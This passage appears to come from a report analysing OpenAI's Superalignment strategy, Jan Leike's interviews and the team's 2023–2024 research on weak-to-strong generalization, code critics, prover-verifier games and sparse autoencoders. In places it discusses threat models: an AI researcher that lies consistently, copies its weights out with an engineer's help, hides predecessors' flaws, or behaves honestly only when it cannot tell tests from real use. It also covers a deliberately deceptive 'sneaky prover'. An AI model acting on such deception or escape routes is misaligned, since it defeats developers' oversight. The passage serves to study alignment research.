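Wiblin summed up the plan as aligning GPT-5, working with GPT-5 to align GPT-6, and then working with both to align GPT-7. Leike agreed. Under this plan, each model would first be a product and then help with alignment research, so the company's release schedule and its alignment research would advance together. The assistant used in scalable oversight could also be a product. Leike imagined a later version of ChatGPT fact-checking a textbook written by another AI.

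For the plan to work, some model in the series must become useful at alignment research before its successors become too dangerous to build without that help. GPT-4 had not been useful enough, and Leike accepted that GPT-5 might not be either, in which case the team would turn to GPT-6. Each model must also be only slightly more capable than the last, because GPT-5 may be able to evaluate a slightly better system reasonably well but not a far better one.

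Neither condition has much to do with public release, since a model can help oversee its successor without ever being released. OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before the public did, and Leike gave this kind of early access as a reason to do alignment research inside an AI company.

OpenAI could still learn something about an assistant's reliability by releasing it. If millions of programmers use a model to find bugs, the company will soon hear about its false alarms, because programmers waste time on them. It will hear much less about missed bugs, because a programmer who is told the code has no bugs usually stops looking. When an assistant oversees another AI, missed problems are the errors that matter most.

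The automated researcher might never be a product. Leike thought of it as an internal tool, so the system OpenAI planned to trust most could be one the public had never tested. Wiblin pointed out that a misaligned model could be dangerous even while only its developers were using it, although people tend to think of a model as safe until it is out on the internet. Leike agreed, and said safety reviews had to start before the training run. Iterative deployment covers this case only to the extent that the internal system resembles earlier models that OpenAI has released.

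### What failures in use could teach

Leike told Wiblin that his team needed "some kind of feedback signal from the real world", and that without progress on models like GPT-5 it would be hard to claim progress towards the final goal. Public use had also given the team research questions. Users' success at jailbreaking ChatGPT was one of the team's main examples of training that had generalized badly.

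Lessons from use carry over only if the failures of today's models resemble those of later ones, and Leike was cautious about assuming this. One of Wiblin's listeners asked why OpenAI didn't first get GPT-4 to the point where no jailbreak worked. Leike replied that the work should continue but that getting very good at it wouldn't necessarily help much with superintelligence. He also warned against reading too much into GPT-4 being better aligned than GPT-3.5, because some abilities improve as models grow and then get worse, and because GPT-4 knew little about its own situation as a model in training. He said it would be "kind of a different ballgame" once models did understand this.

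He was more willing to take encouragement from the success of RLHF. He argued that if OpenAI had failed to align even current systems, everyone would have become more pessimistic, so success should make them more optimistic. It should, but the increase in optimism need not be as large as the drop would have been after a failure. Suppose RLHF had a 90 percent chance of working on weak models if superintelligence is easy to align, and a 70 percent chance if it is hard. Someone who initially thought "easy" and "hard" equally likely should raise their probability of "easy" to 56 percent after a success, or lower it to 25 percent after a failure. These numbers are invented, but anyone who expected RLHF to work on weak models regardless of how hard superintelligence is to align should have learned very little about that difficulty from seeing it work.

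### Products and the compute bill

OpenAI had said since 2020 that sales would help pay for research, and Leike's strategy needed a lot of expensive hardware. He described it to Filan as turning compute into alignment. For example, a critic that writes twenty criticisms and submits the best one uses more compute than one that writes a single criticism, but it helps the human reviewer more.

RLHF also gave AI companies a commercial reason to fund this kind of alignment research, because it made their models more useful and therefore more valuable. Leike thought this explained why so much of the research took place inside those companies, and he saw it as good for the field. It probably was good for work with a commercial use, but companies have much less reason to fund research on problems that their present customers will never notice.

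In 2023, researchers mostly didn't know how to spend money in ways that would help. Leike said his team had nothing that was really ready to run at scale. The team could in principle have extended its automatic neuron explanations from GPT-2, which has roughly 300,000 neurons, to GPT-4. But this would have cost a great deal, and he thought the explanations weren't yet good enough to justify the expense.

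Spending on alignment research also has to keep up with everything else the revenue pays for. A sceptical listener asked Wiblin to find out whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on capabilities even faster than on alignment. Leike thought this was the wrong comparison and preferred to compare the 20 percent pledge with earlier investments in alignment, over which it was a very large increase. But in February OpenAI had written that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress" needed to rise. The listener's question was much closer to that standard than Leike's answer, though spending isn't the same as progress.

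Alignment's share also had a limit. When Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent, Leike said people could reasonably doubt that the company could deliver a much larger share and still train leading models. The budget for alignment research thus depended on the growth in capabilities that made the research urgent.

### Would there be enough time?

OpenAI expected a gradual transition to give people time to adapt, and alignment researchers also needed time. In a passage that LessWrong commenters quoted repeatedly, the company said that many of its staff thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow.

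The safety argument for wanting AGI to arrive soon depends on what researchers call a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use once they worked out how to build AGI. Chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year. If the world stopped AI research for a decade and then resumed it, the first AGI might run on a laptop, and its developers could scale it up almost at once. If AGI arrived while it still needed a huge amount of hardware, later progress would have to wait for more hardware.

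*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends this view and adds that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some time now to get more later. That seems right for experimental research, because people can run experiments on dangerous capabilities only once some model has them. But the extra time may never come, because a company has much less control over whether takeoff is slow than over how soon AGI arrives.

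One commenter argued that if AGI came within a few years, developers would still have plenty of room to increase their spending on compute, so the overhang would be large. Another pointed out that Altman was raising money to manufacture AI chips, which would increase the supply of compute, and suspected that the overhang argument was a rationalisation. It is hard to see why someone mainly worried about an overhang would want to make chips more plentiful, although OpenAI might have answered that steady growth in chips is different from a sudden surplus.

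Leike told Filan that a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely", and mentioned game-playing systems such as AlphaGo that had improved greatly from week to week. Learning from public release would hardly work in such a takeoff, because OpenAI had needed months of use to turn ChatGPT's mistakes into corrections for GPT-4, and several generations of AI might go by in that time. Automated researchers might keep up, and Leike hoped they could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". One thousand years of work a week would take about 52,000 human researchers.

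On this view, the two halves of OpenAI's strategy seem to prepare for different futures more than they work together. OpenAI would learn the most from releasing models if progress were slow, whereas an automated researcher would become indispensable if progress were fast. But that researcher would have to exist and have earned some trust before the fast period began. Wiblin raised this problem, and Leike's only answer was to prepare as much as possible in advance.

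### Trusting the first researcher

Filan raised with Leike the most basic objection to the plan. To do good alignment research, an AI would have to be clever, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Such an AI sounds dangerous. If OpenAI could make it safe enough to use, what alignment problems would be left for it to solve?

Leike thought the much harder problem of superintelligence would remain. A superintelligence would do every kind of task, and he wanted more certainty than tests could give. He also thought that aligning the next model was "a substantially easier problem" than aligning something vastly smarter than people. If human researchers could align the next model, an AI as smart as they were should be able to align the one after that.

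This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it means OpenAI would have to get every handover right. If each handover had an independent 95 percent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, five in a row would succeed 77 percent of the time and ten in a row 60 percent. The true odds could be better, because a trustworthy automated researcher might catch its predecessor's mistakes, or worse, because a misaligned one might hide them. When Wiblin suggested that the project could fail at the first handover without anyone noticing, Leike agreed that this was one of the central problems.

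Leike was more hopeful about the danger posed by the automated researcher itself. He told Filan that an AI that knows an enormous number of facts isn't particularly scary. The skills that mattered were lying consistently and copying its own weights out of the company's computers, perhaps by persuading an engineer to help. OpenAI could measure those skills separately and compare them with the system's usefulness for research. The plan would work only if the useful skills arrived before the dangerous ones. Wiblin wondered whether escaping and inventing a biological weapon might turn out to be easier than aligning AI. Leike was "pretty optimistic" that they would not, but he said there was a lot of uncertainty and gave no strong reason for his optimism. Ordinary computer security would help for a while, but he said developers would eventually have to show that the system did not want to escape.

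Leike thought language models were a promising place to start because their basic training only rewards them for predicting the next word. Filan objected that much of the text they learn from is written by people with long-term goals. A scientist, for example, writes a paper to advance a project or a career, and a model that predicts papers well might pick up similar goals. Leike replied that training tends to find simple patterns first. Simulating a person with long-term plans is very complicated, so he expected models to learn it late.

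His reply concerns a model that has had only its basic training, but OpenAI would train an automated researcher further to do research well. That training could teach it to pursue goals even if predicting text had not. Leike planned to reduce this risk by rewarding only small, separate tasks, which would make the model somewhat less capable.

In the same discussion, Leike was fairly sure that capable models would understand what people want, because they have read so much human writing. He was clear that understanding is not enough, and compared the remaining danger to "this really, really competent sociopath" who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it.

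### Research that also makes AI more powerful

A system that can design and run alignment experiments can also run experiments on making AI more capable. OpenAI could use the results to train a stronger model, which would do better research and speed up the development of its own successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. One LessWrong commenter who thought Altman was neglecting this danger pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is the best-known argument that an AI expert at reprogramming itself could make large gains very quickly. Others in the discussion had read the same arguments and found them implausible, and one put the chance of such a fast takeoff at 1 to 5 percent.

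Leike did not dispute that the same system could do both kinds of work. But he expected the process to be slower than it sounds, because training a large model takes months and nobody knew how many easy improvements were left. In the meantime, people could use the existing system for alignment research. He told Wiblin that his team's job was to make sure people could trust a system that was good at machine learning research to do alignment research when it arrived. He rejected the common reading that the team was trying to build such a system, since that would happen "whether OpenAI does it or not". This division of labour is reasonable within a company, but it is a weaker defence of the company as a whole, because OpenAI was one of the few organisations with a serious chance of building the system first.

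His other argument was that alignment had far fewer researchers than capabilities did, so if automation helped both fields equally, alignment would gain more. Whether this is true depends on what "equally" means. If, say, 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, and AI makes each of them ten times as productive, the ratio between the fields stays at one to ten. If AI instead adds 10,000 virtual researchers to each field, the two are almost level. If capabilities gets four times the compute, and so 40,000 virtual researchers to alignment's 10,000, the ratio is about one to four.

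In the cases with virtual researchers, the human head start stops mattering once AI does most of the work, and the outcome depends on how a company divides its compute. Leike's argument therefore holds only if alignment gets a large and lasting share of compute, and if AI is as good at alignment research as at capabilities research. But Leike himself had said that the industry would automate coding and experiments anyway, while automating decisions about what alignment researchers should study would take special effort. If so, capabilities research would get virtual researchers before alignment research did.

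### Mistakes that look like progress

OpenAI's plan relied on people being able to judge alignment research more easily than they could produce it. Leike told Wiblin that peer review sometimes misses fake research for decades, and that human fraudsters have far less time to prepare than a million copies of an AI would. Wiblin asked whether the project could fail simply because it had too few people to check everything. Leike said scalable oversight was supposed to solve this problem, so his answer depended on research his team had not yet done.

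A listener asked how OpenAI would know that an alignment method proposed by an AI would keep working up to superintelligence. Leike thought the question wrongly assumed that OpenAI would accept the AI's solution without checking it. The AI would propose a way to align the next model, people would study the results, and OpenAI would publish them and ask others whether the proposal was a good idea. Automated tools would monitor the AI as it worked.

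This makes an obvious mistake unlikely to survive. A method that works only until models reach some new level of ability is harder to catch. Suppose an automated researcher invents a form of training that keeps models honest as long as they can't tell a test from real use. It works on the next two models. OpenAI publishes the results, outside researchers reproduce them, and customers are happy. Then a model arrives that can tell the difference, and the training no longer keeps it honest. Everyone had checked the work carefully and the evidence was genuine, but it came from models that couldn't tell a test from real use.

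Public release helps with the blunders, because users would soon complain if a new method made GPT-5 less helpful or easier to trick. It does little about the hidden flaw, and a run of successful products could make people overconfident in the method. *Can we safely automate alignment research* later argued that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest. This fits the same pattern, since work whose results show up in the next model is much easier to check than a claim about models that nobody has built.

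Leike had a related worry about his own team's measurements. The automatic scores for the team's neuron explanations were good enough for comparing methods, but he didn't think optimising them would produce what he was looking for. He said that finding a measure one could safely optimise was to some extent the core of the alignment problem. An automated researcher would heavily optimise whatever measure people gave it.

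### A race that uses up the time

OpenAI's competitors also learned from the release of ChatGPT that chatbots could be enormously popular. When asked whether the release had raised or lowered the risk of human extinction, Leike called it a hard question, then said it "probably would have been better to wait with ChatGPT" and release it a little later. He thought the public would eventually have discovered how good language models were anyway, and he was glad the release had got people talking about AI's risks.

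Those benefits were real, but releases also left his own project less time. If a release brings dangerous systems forward by one year, a team with a four-year plan has three years left and must work a third faster to finish in time. One LessWrong commenter accepted that AGI arriving soon might make coordination between companies easier, but only if those companies were trying to coordinate. The commenter thought ChatGPT had shortened the time available and made coordination harder. Another replied that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid speeding up the race, so the company did sometimes act on the concern.

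In March 2023 Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, publicly asked whether it was wise to rush to integrate language models "everywhere in the economy", given how poorly people understood them. A few days later OpenAI announced plugins, which let GPT-4 use other online services. Leike told Wiblin that plugins did nothing that developers couldn't already do through the API, and that the people building them had thought about the risks. His advice was aimed at users, and he wanted them to test the model's limits before relying on it. Even so, plugins made the rapid integration he had questioned much easier.

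OpenAI had named "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of the harms that could make it "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment", but it didn't say how it would recognise that moment. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the company to an oil firm that promises to act responsibly once climate change becomes a crisis, while continuing to sell oil. The post suggested that even a sincere firm would keep waiting for a final proof that never came. The comparison is fair about the incentive to wait, but a little unfair overall, because OpenAI did learn things about safety from its products, while selling oil teaches a firm nothing about the climate.

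Leike replied to calls for a halt by saying that stopping is much harder than it sounds. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors would carry on. If the five leading companies all promised to stop, start-ups would replace them. Chips would keep improving, so someone would have to persuade the chip makers to stop as well, and then their equipment suppliers. He did not think this was impossible, but he wanted a plan in case nobody managed it. Wiblin suggested asking whether it was harder to get 1 percent more time or to make alignment research 1 percent faster. Leike favoured speeding up the research, because so few people worked on it that each new person could make a real difference.

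The choice is less clear for a company that is one of the leaders in the race, because it can also gain time by releasing less, or later. Leike's plan also needed a way to slow down in the end. If capabilities got far ahead of alignment, he told Wiblin, it would be time to say "Hey, we should all chill out", and all the leading companies would have to work out together what to do. A listener wanted OpenAI to promise not to release systems above a certain capability level without broad scientific agreement that they were aligned. Leike made no such promise, but said he didn't think the world would let anyone build something catastrophically dangerous, and that at OpenAI the nonprofit board would have the last word.

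In September 2026 OpenAI published an essay promising that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Its author also wrote that technical work would not be enough and that "broader interventions are required".

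## What the Superalignment team tried and found, 2023 to 2024

In its ten months, the Superalignment team studied techniques that might align an automated alignment researcher, but it never built one. In December 2023 the team published its best-known result, that a large model trained on a small model's flawed answers usually becomes more accurate than the small model. Three more papers came out in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team. They covered AI critics that find bugs in code, solutions that a weaker model can check, and a way of breaking GPT-4's internal activity into parts that people might understand.

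### A small model in place of a person

No superhuman model existed in 2023, so researchers could not study people supervising one. Earlier researchers had either worked on theory and toy problems or studied people supervising ordinary models, whose work people could mostly still judge. In experiments that OpenAI published that December, Collin Burns's group on the Superalignment team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. The group was looking for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor.

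The large model might learn to repeat its supervisor's mistakes, because training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The group hoped that the large model would already know most of what it needed. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to show the model which question to answer, without teaching it anything new.

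The substitute was also convenient because the experiments needed no human supervisors and worked with any pair of models. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure exactly how much harm the bad labels did. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest, which was roughly as capable as GPT-2.

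The team used three kinds of task. The first was 22 standard language data sets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the team turned into yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 50 percent. The second was chess puzzles from the website Lichess, where the model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modelling, the step of RLHF that predicts people's preferences. For this task, the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, using OpenAI's private data.

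For each task they went through the same steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label a fresh set of examples. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

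They summed up the outcome in one number, the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model scores 78% after training on the small model's labels. The performance gap recovered is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower its score. The measure can make a result sound better than it is. In this example, the large model gets 22% of questions wrong instead of 10%, so weak supervision has more than doubled its errors.

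### Results by task

Large models beat their supervisors in nearly every combination the group tried, though the margin varied widely. On the language tasks, the large models recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half.

Results on chess puzzles were mixed. With the smallest supervisors, large models recovered almost none of the performance gap. The share recovered could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were closer in size, but for any given supervisor, bigger students recovered less. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

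On reward modelling, the large models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. This was the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its products, and OpenAI concluded that RLHF in its existing form would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

The group then looked for ways to do better. Their most successful method was the confidence loss, which rewards the large model for sticking to its own view when it disagrees with its supervisor. In training, a loss is the number that the algorithm tries to make small. The new one was

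loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own verdict)

Here CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and α sets the weight given to the student's own verdict, which is its prediction rounded to yes or no.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30 percent chance of being right and the student gives it 80 percent. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30. The confidence loss instead counts the student's 80 as 100. With α at 0.75, the value the group used for its largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 100, or 82.5 percent, which is close to the student's original estimate. The researchers started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the student had some time to learn the task from its supervisor before its own answers carried much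 weight.

On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. GPT-4, trained by a supervisor about as good as GPT-2, performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The loss slightly hurt the performance of small students. The method assumes that the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor, which was true here because the researchers chose a student that was better at the task. They also set the rounding threshold so that half the answers came out as yes, because they knew that half the correct answers were yes. They said this is practical only when there are few possible answers.

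Another experiment directly tested Leike's plan for reaching superintelligence, in which each model would help align a slightly better one. For chess, the group put two models of intermediate size between the tiny supervisor and the huge student. The tiny model labelled puzzles for the next one up, and each model then labelled new puzzles for the next larger one. This improved the chess results, especially for the largest students. It helped only a little in early experiments on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Small steps therefore helped on the one task where a large gap in size between supervisor and student had been the problem. This gives Leike's idea some support, though the experiment did not test models that might deliberately mislead their successors.

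The reward models did get somewhat better with extra training on the text of ChatGPT conversations, without any information about which answers people had preferred. This raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Students also often improved at first and then got worse as they picked up their supervisor's mistakes. Adding the extra training and stopping at the best moment brought the total to between 30 and 40 percent. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which they called cheating, because nobody supervising a superhuman model would have those answers. They tried about ten other techniques, and none helped consistently.

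### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Burns and his colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their comparison. One was that a superhuman model might be much better at imitating people than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model, since GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and hardly any text written by small language models. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, apparently because those mistakes were hard to predict. A model that was very good at imitating people could easily predict a human reviewer's mistakes, and might learn to give whatever answer the reviewer would give.

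The group tested an extreme version of this by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer. The student could then copy its supervisor by repeating that answer, and weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. The average gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent with ordinary training, and from about 80 percent to about 5 percent with the confidence loss. The test exaggerates the problem, since a real superhuman model would not have the reviewer's opinion written into the question. But the result, which appears in an appendix, matters at least as much for the Superalignment plan as the 80 percent figure does. The good results depended on the supervisor being hard for the student to copy, and human supervisors may be easy for language models to copy because the models are trained on so much human writing.

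The group also found that the type of labelling error matters, as does the number. A student with enough data could become much more accurate than its labels when the group introduced errors at random. But the student barely improved on a supervisor whose every judgement it could reproduce exactly. Human errors are often systematic. For example, contractors who reliably prefer answers that sound confident would be much closer to the second case.

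The other weakness was that GPT-4's training text probably included examples of people doing these tasks. It almost certainly contained simple science questions with their answers, for example, so a weak supervisor only had to draw out what GPT-4 had already learned. Nobody has written down superhuman answers for a future model to train on, and that knowledge might be harder to draw out. To check, the group ran an experiment using newer networks that had learned from images without labels as the students. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6 percent of a standard test right. The better student reached 64.2 percent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent with correct ones, so it recovered about 42 percent of the gap between AlexNet's score and its own score with correct labels. Weak-to-strong generalization can evidently work when the student hasn't been trained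 on examples of the task with answers, at least for recognising images.

People might avoid giving bad labels by supervising only easy cases. The group tested this on chess puzzles because Lichess rates their difficulty. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse, even though all their training labels were correct. Large models often did better on the same test with language tasks.

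Another gap was that the researchers measured how accurate their reward models were but did not use one to train a chatbot, which they listed as future work. RLHF trains a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and these can include answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A reward model that looks accurate on ordinary examples may therefore fail when it is used for training.

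They also listed assumptions that would need to hold for an alignment plan based on their method to succeed. One was that a model with only basic training would be intelligent without having long-term goals of its own. Another was that the first models able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman. They suggested the method might have to bridge a difference of at most 10,000 times in effective compute. They did not claim that any of this was true, and said researchers should test the assumptions or work to make them true.

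*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) made the limits clearer. It gives mathematical bounds on how many errors the strong model will make, along with experiments on language models and small networks. The bounds imply that the strong model does well only if the weak one is already fairly accurate and well calibrated, meaning that when it is 80 percent sure, it is right about 80 percent of the time. They also imply that too much training on weak labels is harmful, as Burns's group had found. For tasks where the model predicts a quantity, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the strong model beats the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree. This fits the success of the confidence loss, which worked by letting the strong model disagree with the weak one.

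However, the condition on the weak model may not hold for OpenAI's original purpose, which was to use weak-to-strong generalization on tasks that people can't judge reliably. On those tasks, human supervisors may be inaccurate or may not know how confident to be.

### Critics that find bugs

Scalable oversight is meant to reduce the mistakes by supervisors that weak-to-strong training accepts. The team's main work on scalable oversight was a model that criticises code, much like the critic in the earlier hospital example. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quoted passages from a program and explained what was wrong with each. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

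To train a critic with human feedback, people have to be able to tell good criticisms from bad ones, which is hard if they don't know where the bugs are. The researchers therefore had contractors insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and write down what it was. To keep the bugs difficult, contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, knowing what a good critic should have found. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

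CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They typically had five years of Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program. The researchers thought the reviewers missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they didn't always know the software libraries involved. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred AI-written criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that without the special training, a model would have needed about thirty times as much compute in its basic training to catch as many inserted bugs.

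CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than people did. This is hard to avoid because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real problem and a false one. The researchers controlled the balance by generating 28 criticisms of each program and picking the one with the best combination of quality and length. They could adjust the preference for length, but didn't know which setting would be best for training. People using CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people alone and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

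In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer along with the criticism and, in 24 percent of cases, decided it deserved a substantially lower rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without a critic, they lowered the rating that much in only 6 percent of cases. The comparison slightly overstates the critic's benefit, since the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged. It also relies on contractors judging criticisms correctly, and Filan worried that a critic might become good at persuading people.

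These results are decent evidence that a critic helps people find bugs in short programs. The hospital reviewer had ten thousand lines to check, while most of the programs in the study were short, none spanned several files, and each bug had to be something a person could point to. McAleese and colleagues also did not find out whether a model trained on critic-assisted ratings would write better code, which was the whole purpose. They said the experiment would be too expensive. Fortune (2024) had reported in May that the Superalignment team never received close to the compute OpenAI had promised it.

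### Solutions that a weaker model can check

The team's other project on oversight was to train a model to produce work that is easier to check, rather than a critic to help people check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began by showing why this might be necessary. They trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for getting the right answer. It became very accurate, but started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its working eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

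The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which judges them. The prover plays two roles. When it is "helpful", it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When it is "sneaky", it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Each round went like this:

1. The researchers trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
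2. They trained the prover against that verifier in both roles, until the sneaky solutions had become as convincing as the helpful ones.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's examples and began again.

The researchers wanted two properties from the theory of mathematical proof. Completeness means the helpful prover gets every problem right and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means no sneaky prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Neural networks won't satisfy either perfectly, so the researchers looked for improvement over the rounds. The verifier did improve, and sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool it.

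The training also helped human readers, although no people took part in it. By the end, contractors found the helpful prover's solutions as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of the solutions were correct. The prover was still less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax, a term they took from Leike, and a company competing on accuracy would be reluctant to accept it. People also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch as the rounds went on, although the researchers warned that this part of the study may have been flawed.

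The method worked within a limited range, when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover was weak and hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool. The researchers thought poor settings might explain some of this, but they also suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. If people are as weak relative to a superintelligence as the smallest verifier was relative to GPT-4, the method will not help them. The method also needs problems with known answers to determine which solutions to reward, and alignment research has very few.

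### Looking inside GPT-4

OpenAI's plan also called for automated searches inside a model for signs of problems. In May 2023, two months before the team existed, OpenAI published an early attempt at this, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of GPT-2's neurons. A model then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the explanation was scored on how well the prediction matched its actual activity.

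A year later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a flaw in this score. One feature became active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it responded to every "stop" still got a high score, because it covered all the cases where the feature was active and the score didn't penalise false predictions enough. Someone relying on such explanations to look for deception would greatly overestimate how much of the model they understood.

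Gao and colleagues looked past single neurons, which often mix several concepts, and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a short list of ingredients. GPT-4's activity at one point in the network is a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list, *z*, whose entries are called latents, and sets all but the *k* largest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from those few:

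*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* to make the rebuilt *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Only a few latents can be active at once, so researchers hope each will represent one recognisable thing, such as a language or a topic.

Earlier autoencoders had been small, partly because many latents in large ones stopped responding to anything. In some of the researchers' own tests, this happened to up to 90 percent of latents. With two changes to the training, they reduced the share to 7 percent in an autoencoder with 16 million latents, which they trained on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Larger autoencoders generally scored better on their measures of quality.

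Gao and colleagues tested how much the autoencoder missed by replacing GPT-4's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent on another common measure, but that score is high because the baseline is GPT-4 with the activity removed entirely, which predicts text very badly. The 10 percent figure is much more informative, and it means the 16 million latents missed much of what made GPT-4 better than a model trained with less compute.

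Many of the GPT-4 latents were also hard to understand because they responded to a mixture of unrelated things. The researchers studied only short passages of 64 tokens and left uses such as spotting unusual behaviour for later work. Their autoencoder was an advance in scale, but no one could yet have used it to certify that an automated researcher was honest.

### Unfinished steps and outside grants

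The team's published work covered the training and interpretability steps of the July 2023 plan much better than the others.

| Step in the July 2023 plan | Published work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training: scalable oversight | Code critics (McAleese and colleagues) | July 2024, after the team's end |
| Training: scalable oversight | Checkable solutions (Kirchner and colleagues) | July 2024, after the team's end |
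| Training: generalization | Weak-to-strong generalization (OpenAI) | December 2023 |
| Validation: automated interpretability | Explanations of GPT-2's neurons | May 2023, before the team formed |
| Validation: automated interpretability | Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | June 2024, after the team's end |
| Validation: automated search for bad behaviour | Little | |
| Stress test with deliberately misaligned models | Little; the sneaky prover comes closest | |

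The missing stress test matters most because OpenAI had wanted to confirm that its techniques could "detect the worst kinds of misalignments". The sneaky prover, a deliberately deceptive model, and the bugs that contractors inserted were similar tests, but each tested a single tool on a narrow task. None of these papers includes a trial in which researchers hid a misaligned model among ordinary ones and ran all their checks on it. Without such a trial, OpenAI had no good way to estimate how often its methods would miss a model that was trying to deceive it.

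OpenAI also funded outside work on the problem through a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, announced in *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for compute and other research expenses. The programme covered the team's own subjects as well as some it had published little about, such as robustness to hostile inputs and better tests of models. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, because OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field.

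Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, announced the Fast Grants programme on 14 December 2023. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his blog, For Our Posterity, gave 18 February 2024 as the application deadline. A commenter under the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, rather than OpenAI. OpenAI disbanded the team about three months after the deadline.

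## The 20 percent compute pledge: what it said and what was delivered

The Superalignment team needed compute for its experiments and would have needed far more to run millions of automated researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. This wording could commit OpenAI to much less than a fifth of its computing power, though many people took it to mean a fifth. The announcement included no schedule or method of measurement.

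### How much, for whom and when

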